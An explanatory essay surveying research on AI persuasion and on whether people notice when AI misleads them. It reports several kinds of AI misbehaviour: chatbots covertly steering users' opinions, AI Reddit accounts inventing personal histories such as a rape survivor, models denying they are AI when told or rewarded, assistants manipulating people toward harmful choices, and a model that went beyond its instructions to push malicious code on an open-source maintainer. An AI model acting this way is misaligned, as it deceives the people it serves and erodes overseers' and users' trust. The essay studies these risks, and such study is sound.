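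The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that it will be in people's interest to believe a very capable AI because it will usually be right, which makes the usual picture of a door-to-door salesman wrong. Whether the AI could mislead them would depend on whether they notice the rare occasion when something is off and care enough to look into it. It would need little charisma to mislead people who had stopped checking what it told them.

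This kind of influence has limits too. A companion that pushed too hard could spoil the relationship it depends on, and the user's friends may notice a change. Developers would also find it harder to train a model for this, because if it takes six months to learn whether an approach worked, the model gets very few chances to improve. It is much less certain how well AI would do at this than at persuading people in a short chat, because researchers have mostly studied short chats.

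### Persuading a whole population

The strongest doubts about superhuman persuasion concern whole societies. On LessWrong, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel argued that fields differ in how much skill can achieve. Nobody can be brilliant at noughts and crosses, while a few chess players can beat everyone else. He thinks the ceiling on political skill is fairly low, because society is noisy and people resist hostile persuasion. Famous politicians rose to power only once or twice, he says, and may simply have been the right person at the right moment. He also argues that success in sales, beyond a modest level of skill, depends mostly on finding the right customers and making many attempts.

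The discussion that followed produced at least one plausible exception, the US president Lyndon Johnson. Another participant accepted the argument about speeches and slogans, which have to be the same for everyone, but not about messages written for one person. The point about sales may even count against Gietelink Oldenziel, because an AI could find the right customers and make many attempts far more cheaply than a human salesforce.

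Noise also matters less over many conversations. If an AI wins over one more person in every hundred than a human would, nobody could detect the difference in a hundred conversations, but in ten million it would come to about 100,000 people. The AI would first have to get ten million people to talk to it, and that may be the main bottleneck. Participants in experiments have agreed to pay attention, which Tadepalli calls "easy-mode persuasion". He found no sign that AI had swung the 2026 US midterm elections. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise accepts that AI can persuade people but thinks turning this into influence on the world may be harder.

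People also tend to keep their opinions. Barnes noted that only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, despite both parties' spending on persuasion. She took this as evidence against there being a very effective method of quick persuasion. It is weaker evidence about AI that talks to people for hours a week, because no party has ever been able to afford that much conversation with voters.

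Societies also resist persuasion. Rivals answer each other's campaigns, and people learn to distrust a new kind of message, as Benquo said they already distrust clever strangers. The thermostat analogy is most convincing here. If two parties rent equally persuasive AI systems, much of their effort may cancel out, as it did among the bettors on Manifold.

The persuasive efforts of two opposing sides will not cancel out if both rent their AI from the same company and that company prefers one of them. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the suppliers of persuasive AI could decide which positions their models will argue for. If the suppliers agree on a question, or if every copy of a misaligned AI has the same aim, there may be no equally good persuader on the other side.

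## What experiments show about AI persuasion

Early experiments that compared language models with human persuaders gave conflicting results. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined those that allowed a direct comparison. They screened 112 papers and kept seven studies, with 17,422 participants in all. On average, the models came out ahead by 0.02 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from no difference. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small.)

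The studies behind that average differed widely. They contained twelve comparisons. In seven, people read one short text instead of having a conversation, and five of the twelve used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were old models by 2025. Tadepalli thinks that most of the variation is explained by the model, the topic and whether people had a conversation or read a single message, and that this is why later experiments with newer models found AI ahead. He may be right, but the meta-analysis is only weak evidence for this. None of these factors had a statistically significant effect on its own, and a formula combining three factors could fit twelve data points fairly well by chance.

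### What makes a model more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published the same month as the meta-analysis, compared models with each other instead of with humans. Hackenburg and colleagues ran experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, using 19 models and 707 political issues. On average, a conversation moved people's views by around 10 points on a 0 to 100 scale, according to Simon, and was 41% to 52% more effective than a single written message.

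How developers trained and instructed a model affected its persuasiveness more than its size or whether it tailored messages to each person's background and opinions. Many people had expected those last two factors to make AI especially persuasive. Extra training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%, and a good prompt increased it by up to 27%. These percentages are relative, so a 51% increase would turn an effect of 8 points into one of about 12. The best prompts told the model to fill its answers with facts and evidence. Kobi Hackenburg, who led the research, said in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) that developers can train very small, freely available models to be as persuasive as the largest commercial ones. If so, a company that restricts access to its best model won't prevent anyone from getting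 persuasive AI.

Researchers checked 466,769 claims made by AI models and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also consistently made them less accurate. One possible reason is that a model trying to make as many factual claims as possible runs out of accurate ones, though nobody has shown that this is the cause.

In a study published in *Nature* in 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues tested AI persuasion during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants talked to a model that supported a randomly chosen leading candidate. According to Simon, these conversations changed people's preferences between candidates more than traditional video advertisements do, and most of the persuasion again came from relevant facts and evidence. Tadepalli puts the effect at several times that of a typical political advertisement. Most political advertisements have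 very small effects, but the finding is still notable because people usually hold firmer views about presidents and prime ministers than about obscure policies.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

None of this showed whether AI could beat people who are good at persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues tested that in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. The experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The researchers preregistered all four, meaning they publicly recorded their plans before collecting any data.

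The first three experiments worked in the same way:

1. A participant rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy, using three questions scored from 0 to 100.
2. A computer assigned them at random to a human persuader, an AI persuader, or a chat with an AI about something neutral.
3. They exchanged text messages with their partner, usually for about 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether the partner was human.
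4. They rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change with the change among people who had the neutral chat.

The AI persuaders were ordinary commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, prompted to rely on information. Their human rivals were talented amateurs and elite debaters. To find the amateurs, the researchers ran a three-week, four-round tournament with 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the top tenth. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy positions, picking those they expected to argue best. The most persuasive debaters and tournament winners could earn prizes of up to £1,000, plus a bonus for each conversation based on how well they did compared with the AI.

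| Human persuaders | Number | Pay per hour | Preparation | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | About 13 practice conversations in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | About 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |

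AI moved opinion by about 13 points on average, over 50% more than the best human group did. Among people who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

A few exceptional people could be more persuasive than the AI even if the average person isn't, so the researchers estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. None of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's. The highest, for a debater who had received extra coaching, was 9.9 points. Each person held only about 8 to 25 conversations, so the researchers used a method that pulls unusual scores towards the group's average, which makes an exceptional person harder to spot. Without that adjustment, three estimates were significantly above the AI's by the usual standard. Chance alone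 would have produced about 16 if everyone had been exactly as good as the AI, so this isn't evidence that any of the three was better.

The humans may have been at some disadvantage. They could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for an answer. The researchers imposed these rules to keep AI-written text out of the humans' messages, but a real campaign worker could have a file of good replies ready. The canvassers had presumably gained much of their experience in person, where a friendly manner matters more than typing speed. Participants might also have guessed which partners were machines, since the AI answered in under a second with nearly 300 words. It isn't clear whether guessing this would have made the AI more or less persuasive.

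### Speed, length and the number of claims

In the second experiment, the researchers tried to close the gap between the debaters and the AI from both sides. They brought back 43 of the debaters and gave them two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and what the AI would have said at any point.

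The debaters learned to argue more like the AI. Their messages became 19% longer, and they made 54% more claims that someone could check. But they moved opinion by only one point more than before, which could easily be chance. Compared with the AI's performance in the same experiment, coaching reduced the gap from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The lead of 4.6 points in the table is smaller than 6.0 because it uses the AI's average over three experiments.)

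In the first experiment, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers then held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost 4.2 points and tied with the coached debaters. It had more exchanges per conversation than they did (6.4 compared with 4.7), so each of its messages may have been slightly less persuasive than theirs.

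This is good evidence that the AI did not win by choosing words unusually well. It doesn't show whether length or speed mattered more, because the researchers changed both together. The cap may also have had side effects, since a model told to be brief might write worse short messages than one trained to write them.

The researchers think the AI won because it could fit more claims into the conversation. They used software to pick out and check factual claims, and counted about 37 per conversation for the unrestricted AI and 12 for the slowed one. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. After they adjusted for the number of claims in each conversation, the difference between humans and AI was too small to distinguish from zero.

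Participants' ratings fit this account. People who talked to the slowed AI gave ratings about 12 points lower than those who talked to the unrestricted AI, both for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how pleasant it was were only 6 or 7 points lower. Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, shared values or listening did no better than those who said they relied on facts.

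Still, the researchers did not assign persuaders to make a particular number of claims, so the link between claims and persuasion may not be causal. The coached debaters made 50% more claims than before, with almost no detectable gain in persuasion. They were still far below the AI's 37, however, so the increase may have been too small to matter much. If the number of claims does cause persuasion, each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person cares about. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the items on it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did, which fits the last explanation well.

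### Petitions and donations

Changing an answer on a questionnaire commits people to nothing, so the AI Security Institute, a British government body that studies the risks of advanced AI and took part in most of this research, has also measured what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in which models tried to get them to sign real petitions or give money to charity. Conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points, or about one extra signature for every five people.

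The petition study also found that a model's effect on opinions can be a poor predictor of its effect on actions. The fact-filled conversations that do best at changing opinions did less well at getting people to act. This complicates the claim that AI is persuasive because it can produce so many facts, since the skill AI used to beat the debaters may not be the one that gets someone to sign a petition.

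For the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore changed the AI's instructions, telling it to explain what a donation would achieve, an approach that had worked in the petition study. Eighteen canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023 competed with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to give the charity some or all of a £1 bonus.

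People who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more on average than those who had a neutral chat, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave donated larger amounts. The researchers describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers, but the exact multiple is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The AI's lead of 14.7p is much too large to be chance.

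Linch thinks the comparison with fundraisers overstates what the experiment found, because people who give away some of a £1 bonus may not behave the same way with larger sums. That seems right. The participants had also only just received the money, and few people dislike the charity. A canvasser usually has to persuade a stranger to hand over bank details and pay every month, and nobody has tested whether an AI would be three times as good at that.

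### How long the effects last

In September 2026, the researchers contacted everyone again. Just over two thirds of the people from the first three experiments (2,782) rated their agreement a second time, between five and ten months after their conversations (median ten months).

| | Straight after the conversation | A median of ten months later |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
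| Effect of human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (indistinguishable from zero) |

Most of the AI's effect had gone. Linch notes, however, that in an earlier study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. The two results are compatible, because changes in opinion may fade slowly over a year, and people may be less likely to return to a belief they have examined and dropped than to drift back to an earlier policy opinion.

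Hackenburg and colleagues did not preregister the follow-up, so its results warrant a little less confidence than the main ones. But it helps to answer the common objection that participants in such experiments just give the answer they think the researchers want, since few people would remember to do that ten months later. About 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with about 5% of the humans'. The researchers had thought the AI's effect might fade faster, because its long, rapid replies left people less time to think of objections.

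The researchers found no lasting effect on donations. When they gave people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, those who had talked to the AI did not donate detectably more than the others.

The fading of the persuasive effect matters little to a campaign that talks to voters in the last week before an election, or to a fundraiser who already has the money. Anyone who wanted a lasting change would have to keep talking to people, but most of the evidence comes from studies of single conversations.

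### A chatbot with a hidden agenda

The best test of repeated persuasion in ordinary use came out in November 2026. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot with the usual features of commercial ones, such as web search and a voice mode. For the first four weeks, they paid people to do weekly tasks with it, such as planning trips and checking political claims, so that they would get used to it. For the next eight weeks, people chose their own subjects, and the researchers paid them to have at least ten conversations a week. The researchers divided 3,160 of them at random into three groups for this second period:

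- One group kept the ordinary chatbot.
- The second used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the person's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It was to bring this up only where it fitted naturally, and at most once in a relevant conversation.
- The third used the ordinary chatbot, and then had one conversation at the end in which an AI openly argued against their view.

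The researchers chose basic income because few people have firm opinions about it and because it can come up in conversations about jobs, money or AI. They expected nearly everyone in the second group to encounter the arguments, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even then, 40% of the second group never saw basic income mentioned.

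| | Effect in standard deviations | Effect on a five-point scale | Estimated change in a vote on a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 0.05 points | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 0.49 points | 21 percentage points |

The open conversation moved people by about an eighth of the scale, or roughly 12 points out of 100. Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar effect with British participants and different issues, so the laboratory effect looks reliable. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved people about a tenth as far, and its effect on the imagined vote was too small to distinguish from zero.

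Lack of opportunity explains only part of the difference. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who received the arguments because of the hidden instructions was about 0.068 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had suggested more openings for the subject received over twice as many of these arguments as those with the fewest, but their views didn't change any more than the others' did. A passing mention may be a weak way to persuade anyone. When the hidden persuader raised basic income, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open chat.

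Some of the remaining gap may come from the effect fading over time. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, while many people in the second group had last seen an argument days or weeks earlier. Among those who had an opening for the subject in the final 24 hours, the effect was about three times the average for the whole group. This isn't a fair comparison, because people who talk about the economy on a given day may differ from those who don't, but it suggests that timing explains part of the tenfold gap.

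A smaller test within the same study points to a more worrying influence. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had been told to take either a favourable or a balanced view. The favourable version shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. A slanted chatbot therefore had a moderate effect when users set out to discuss the topic, but very little when the slant had to be worked into other conversations.

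How often users raise a topic then matters. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. These shares are small, but 0.5% of a hundred million conversations would be 500,000. A company would have many more chances to influence people on money or health than on an election.

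### Looking for persuasion outside the laboratory

Tadepalli argues that AI has not been as persuasive in the real world as in experiments. American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the midterm elections of November 2026. Republicans spent about 90% of that and lost heavily. If the advertisements had won people over late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but in key races Democrats did about four points better than predicted.

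This evidence is weaker than it looks. It concerns AI-generated advertisements, whereas the experiments found AI to be most persuasive in conversation. Many things also affect an election, and if AI had won Republicans one extra vote in every hundred, a four-point error in the other direction would have hidden it.

His figures on campaign chatbots are more relevant. A few campaigns used them to exchange text messages with voters. In one campaign, only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and between 10% and 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 100,000 people who received a message, about 1,700 replied and 170 to 340 had a long conversation. Even if the chatbot had changed the minds of half the people who had long conversations, it would have won at most 170 votes.

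Tadepalli also looks at propaganda by foreign governments. OpenAI's first report on the use of its models for such propaganda, published in 2024, described five operations. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far campaigns spread, and many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Simon attributes such failures to the difficulty of getting people's attention, which he considers harder than persuading them. AI makes talking to people almost free, but it reduces the cost of reaching them much less. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, including the cost of reaching voters, compared with about $100 for traditional methods. Any campaign would welcome savings of a quarter to a half, but they fall far short of what the writers on AI risk fear.

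Linch rates current AI below the median professional because of this same gap between experiments and the world. The rating combines how well AI persuades people who are listening with how well it gets them to listen. A salesman whom nobody lets in sells nothing, but that doesn't show he is bad at selling. If the skill includes getting in, as it does for most salesmen, Linch has a point, because in the experiments the AI was given an audience.

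### Whether it is too early to tell

Campaigns may not have had time to learn what works. Hackenburg and colleagues published their results in June 2026, five months before the midterms, and only a few campaigns tried chatbots. People are also growing more used to asking AI for advice, so a voter who ignores a campaign's text message may soon ask a chatbot the same question unprompted. Velez and colleagues expect that opportunities for persuasion may grow as a result. This argument about the future is reasonable, but anyone who makes it concedes that AI has had little effect so far.

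Successful covert persuasion would also be hard to detect. OpenAI could report only the operations it caught, and the clumsy ones may have been easiest to catch. But this argument is weak on its own, because it could explain away any lack of evidence. The hidden-agenda experiment weakens it further, at least for chatbots that slip political opinions into everyday conversations, because the researchers knew exactly where to look and found very little.

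Persuasion aimed at only a few people would never show up in polls or election results. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) cites reports that people linked to governments have used AI to build false identities and get IT jobs at Western companies. It also describes an incident in the summer of 2026 in which a model, trying to solve a security exercise, went beyond its instructions and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. Neither example shows that AI is better at this kind of persuasion than a human con artist.

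Linch himself points out that experiments may underestimate what AI can do, because researchers usually test models that are some months old and can't ethically let an AI lie or exploit people as a criminal would. He notes that GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile of human writers in an OpenAI test where contractors rated its arguments, and at about the 98th in a covert Reddit experiment where it invented personal histories. The difference may not all come from the lying, since the OpenAI test measured ratings and the Reddit experiment measured changes of mind.

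The models that beat the debaters had also received no special training in persuasion. Such training increased the effect by up to half in the earlier experiments with 19 models, so a developer could probably build a more persuasive system. Training could probably also make the chatbot with the hidden agenda more persuasive, since it differed from the ordinary one only in its instructions. Velez and colleagues reply that a company could get a larger effect by having the chatbot raise politics more often or argue harder, but that users would then be more likely to notice. Even their restrained version made people slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot.

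The reply about hidden ability therefore works better against Linch than against Simon. A more persuasive model would win over more of the people who talk to it, but better arguments will not persuade the 98% of voters who never reply.

### Long relationships, high stakes and people who resist

Experiments provide the least evidence about the situations that writers on AI risk worry about most. In nearly all of them, the persuader and the participant were strangers who talked once. Velez and colleagues followed people for three months, but their chatbot was an assistant that occasionally brought up one policy, rather than a companion that someone confides in every night. The AI Security Institute has begun to study such relationships. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes experiments in which people came to want more of an AI's company while enjoying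 it less. Attachment was strongest when the AI sought a relationship moderately rather than as hard as it could. But attachment isn't the same as influence over opinions. To find out whether an AI could pass Barnes's companion test, researchers would have to give people a companion that took sides and track their views for months, which would be hard to justify ethically.

The stakes were also low. Participants risked at most £1 or signed a petition, and none had to break a rule, lose a friend or endanger a job. The petition study found that success in changing opinions doesn't reliably predict success in prompting even these small actions, so it isn't safe to assume that it predicts success with large ones. An AI trained to get people to make large sacrifices might also find methods that it had no reason to try in these experiments.

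Finally, few participants had any reason to resist. Disagreement alone did not protect them, since AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who started out less favourable to the position. But people paid to discuss a policy they oppose are in a very different position from Yudkowsky's gatekeepers, who set out to refuse. The donation test came closest to the gatekeepers' situation, because participants could keep whatever they didn't donate. A harder test might give people £500, warn them that the AI will try to persuade them to give it away, and let them leave whenever they like.

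## Whether people notice when AI misleads them

The second premise of the worry is that people would not notice an AI's influence on them. But a person might notice several different things, and noticing one may not help with the others:

| What someone might notice | Example | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker is an AI | A voter realises that a friendly stranger online is a chatbot | Whether its claims are true, and what it is trying to achieve |
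| A claim is false | A patient looks up a statistic and finds that it is wrong | Whether the speaker meant to mislead, and which facts the speaker left out |
| The speaker has an aim | A shopper works out that an assistant earns commission on one brand | Which of its claims to discount, and by how much |
| Something other than good reasons changed their mind | A donor realises that they gave out of guilt | Whether anyone meant to make them feel guilty |

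Someone who asks ChatGPT for advice knows that it is an AI but may know nothing about its aims. A seller's chatbot can mislead customers without making false claims by mentioning only the favourable studies. In Yudkowsky's AI-box experiments, where he played an AI trying to persuade a gatekeeper to release it, most gatekeepers did so even though they knew what he wanted.

### A secret experiment on Reddit

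Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. They used r/changemyview, a forum on the website Reddit with almost four million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who reconsiders or modifies the opinion awards a "delta" to the comment responsible. The researchers, who have stayed anonymous, described their method in a draft called *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025):

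1. Software picked out new posts that a language model could answer without knowing about events after 2023.
2. It assigned each post at random to one of three kinds of reply. One kind used only the post. Another also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a separate model guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. The third came from a model trained to imitate comments that had earned deltas.
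3. The software generated 16 replies, and another model chose the best in a knockout contest.
4. A researcher checked the reply for harmful content, and one of the team's accounts posted it after a random delay, typically about a quarter of an hour.

The accounts commented on 1,061 posts. After dropping those that had since disappeared, the researchers had 478 to analyse.

| Kind of comment | Share that earned a delta | Percentile among all regular users | Percentile among experts |
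|---|---|---|---|
| AI, tailored to the poster | 18.0% | 99th | 98th |
| AI, using only the post | 16.8% | 98th | 96th |
| AI, imitating successful comments | 9.0% | 88th | 75th |
| Human comments | 2.7% | | |

The last row makes the AI look better than it should, because it includes every direct reply to a post, however casual, while each AI reply was selected over 15 others. The percentiles are fairer because they compare the AI's average with individual users, including experts who had each previously earned at least 30 deltas. The researchers found no statistically significant benefit from guessing the poster's personal details.

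The AI could also invent experiences, which an honest person can't do. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the accounts posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. Readers couldn't have caught these lies by consulting a reference book, but anyone who learned that the writer was a machine would have known they were false.

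According to the draft, users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. This is good evidence that the accounts blended in, but it doesn't show that everyone was fooled, since a reader who suspects a bot may move on without saying so. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, published by the University of Melbourne, says that Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts, but it's unclear whether this happened before the company knew about the experiment. If it did, Reddit's systems caught most of the accounts that users had raised no concerns about.

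### Objections to the experiment

The forum's moderators told its users about the experiment on 26 April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports the dispute that followed. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, thought it had damaged the forum, because people might no longer trust that they were arguing with other people.

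The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone who hadn't agreed to it. That method can compare the quality of arguments, but it can't show whether people notice an AI among them. The researchers were therefore right that they couldn't tell the posters about the experiment, at least at first, but they could have told the moderators.

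In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst compared the forum to a school, where researchers ask the administration before they study the pupils. She would let researchers proceed without participants' consent only if the risk is low, no other method can answer the question, and the answer is worth it. She said they must also tell participants as soon as possible afterwards and let them withdraw their data. Hurst thought that posing as a trauma therapist probably meant the study was not low-risk, though she admitted that she might not have foreseen this if she had been on the ethics committee.

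404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university's ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" beforehand. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice wasn't binding. In their instructions to the model that profiled posters, the researchers falsely stated that these users had given informed consent.

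The university formally warned the lead researcher but said that it had no power to block publication, and that the risks were too small to justify suppressing such important findings. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers then decided not to publish, and Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* adds that they permanently stopped using the data. The university promised to investigate, and its ethics committee promised to review such studies more strictly.

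### Asking a machine whether it is one

A forum user who suspects a bot can ask whether it is one, but the AI Security Institute's *RealityTest*, by Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, shows that this is unreliable. The researchers asked 784 people from 49 countries how they would find out whether they were talking to an AI in various situations. Only 31% of the questions they collected were direct ones such as "Are you an AI?" Other people asked whether the speaker was married, suggested a video call, or requested a cupcake recipe to see whether the speaker would comply. People were much less likely to ask directly in a dating chat, presumably because a real match might take offence.

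The researchers then asked 17 text models and 6 speech models these questions. When asked directly, the text models disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time, depending on the model. The wording of the question made more difference than the choice of model. Adding the instruction "Never say you are AI" cut the disclosure rate to between 3% and 27%. For one version of Anthropic's Claude Opus, the rate fell from nearly 90% to under 5%. Scammers can add the same instruction, so a denial is very weak evidence that the speaker is human.

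In *Is This a Bot?*, Wynne tested eight leading models, and all of them hid that they were AI when told to. Seven also claimed to be human without being told to, if the task rewarded it.

People also do badly when they have a reason to be careful. Gausen describes games in which the AI Security Institute gave 16,000 people an incentive to keep information secret from an AI partner. The AI systems were better than humans at getting it out of them. People may rely partly on speed and length to recognize an AI, and both are easy to disguise. When Hackenburg and colleagues made their AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, people rated it 7.5 points more human-like on a 100-point scale. The Zurich team's software also waited before replying.

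Recognising an AI may protect people less than one would expect. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. A sound argument about teachers' pay is equally sound whether a person or an AI makes it. The speaker's identity matters most when their own life is part of the argument, as it was for the invented survivor and shelter worker.

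### False claims that leave no suspicion

Hackenburg and colleagues used software to check the factual claims in their persuasion experiments, and they asked participants afterwards how much they felt their partner had "lied or made things up". People whose partner had made many false claims were barely more suspicious than people whose partner had made few. The correlation between the share of false claims and this suspicion was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

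The correlation could be weak for reasons other than an inability to spot falsehoods. Automatic fact-checking makes errors, and someone might notice a wrong figure but assume it was an honest mistake. People also had little chance to check what they were told. Even at one minute per claim, checking the unrestricted AI's roughly 37 claims would have taken more than twice as long as the typical conversation. The result therefore applies to people's unaided impressions and doesn't show what they could find out by checking.

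The AI's false claims were as strongly associated as its true ones with people feeling that they had learned a lot. Few people would feel that they had learned from a claim they knew was wrong, so people hadn't simply noticed the errors and forgiven them. False and true claims were also about equally associated with how far people changed their minds.

Developers face this problem as well as voters. If the people who rate a model's answers can't tell a well-founded answer from one that only sounds well founded, training will reward both. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a model before and after this kind of training. The share of its answers that received the top rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. On a benchmark called Marketplace, four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering. This doesn't prove that the evaluators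 were fooled, since they could have noticed that an answer was vague and liked it anyway.

### An assistant with a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice that an assistant is steering them. They gave 233 people imaginary problems to solve with the help of GPT-4o. Some had to choose a product, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medicine, and others had to choose how to deal with an emotional difficulty, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a tracker that needs an expensive subscription or, after the quarrel, blaming oneself for everything.

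People rated the four options, talked to the assistant for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. They had one of three assistants:

- A neutral assistant tried to help them.
- A manipulative assistant had secret instructions to steer them to a particular harmful option. Its instructions promised it 100 points for success, 50 if the person chose another harmful option, and none for the good one.
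- A third assistant had the same instructions and a list of manipulation tactics drawn from psychology, such as charm, guilt trips and false urgency.

All three assistants knew the person's results on a short personality test. Afterwards, people rated the assistant and commented on it in their own words.

| | Neutral assistant | Manipulative assistant | Manipulative assistant with tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
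| **Products** | | | |
| Switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Found the assistant helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| **Emotional problems** | | | |
| Switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Found the assistant helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

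(The paper's abstract has slightly different product figures, 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the manipulative one, but the gap is large either way.)

Sabour and colleagues conclude that people were largely unaware of the manipulation. The figures on hidden motives only partly support this, because the researchers didn't ask about motives, and some people may have suspected one without mentioning it. The helpfulness ratings are weaker evidence, since customers often find a salesman helpful while knowing that he wants a sale. Each group also had only about 39 people, so 13.2% is about five people. For the emotional problems, the differences in how many people mentioned a motive could easily be due to chance.

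One manipulative assistant had only an aim, and the other also had a list of tactics. When people chose between products, the list more than doubled the share who mentioned a hidden motive, but it didn't lead more of them to a harmful option. A company that trained an assistant on how well it influenced choices might therefore end up with one that used few recognisable tricks.

Participants had nothing of their own at stake in these choices and couldn't look up the products, which were fictional. They would probably be more careful with their own money. But they also knew they were in an experiment, and in ordinary life people have less reason to suspect that a familiar assistant is misleading them.

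### How people explain their own change of mind

The Reddit posters who awarded deltas knew that their views had changed and which comment had changed them. Presumably they thought the comment had given them a good reason, but in some cases that reason may have depended on a personal history the AI had invented. People can notice that they have changed their minds and honestly explain why, yet still be wrong about the cause.

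Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment suggests that such accounts are unreliable. Afterwards, the researchers asked people how much their partner had used each of seven methods. The researchers had assigned the AI only one of these, explaining what a donation would achieve, but people rated it higher than the professional canvassers on all seven. The AI's lead was 10.3 points for its assigned method, compared with 15.0 points for helping people plan how they would act and 12.6 points for getting them to build on small commitments.

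The AI may have strayed from its instructions and used the other methods too. But Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the ratings may have been uniformly high partly because people felt generally convinced. If so, people who had just changed their minds said the AI had used whatever method the researchers asked about. Their answers would then not reliably show what had persuaded them, even though nobody had tried to hide it.

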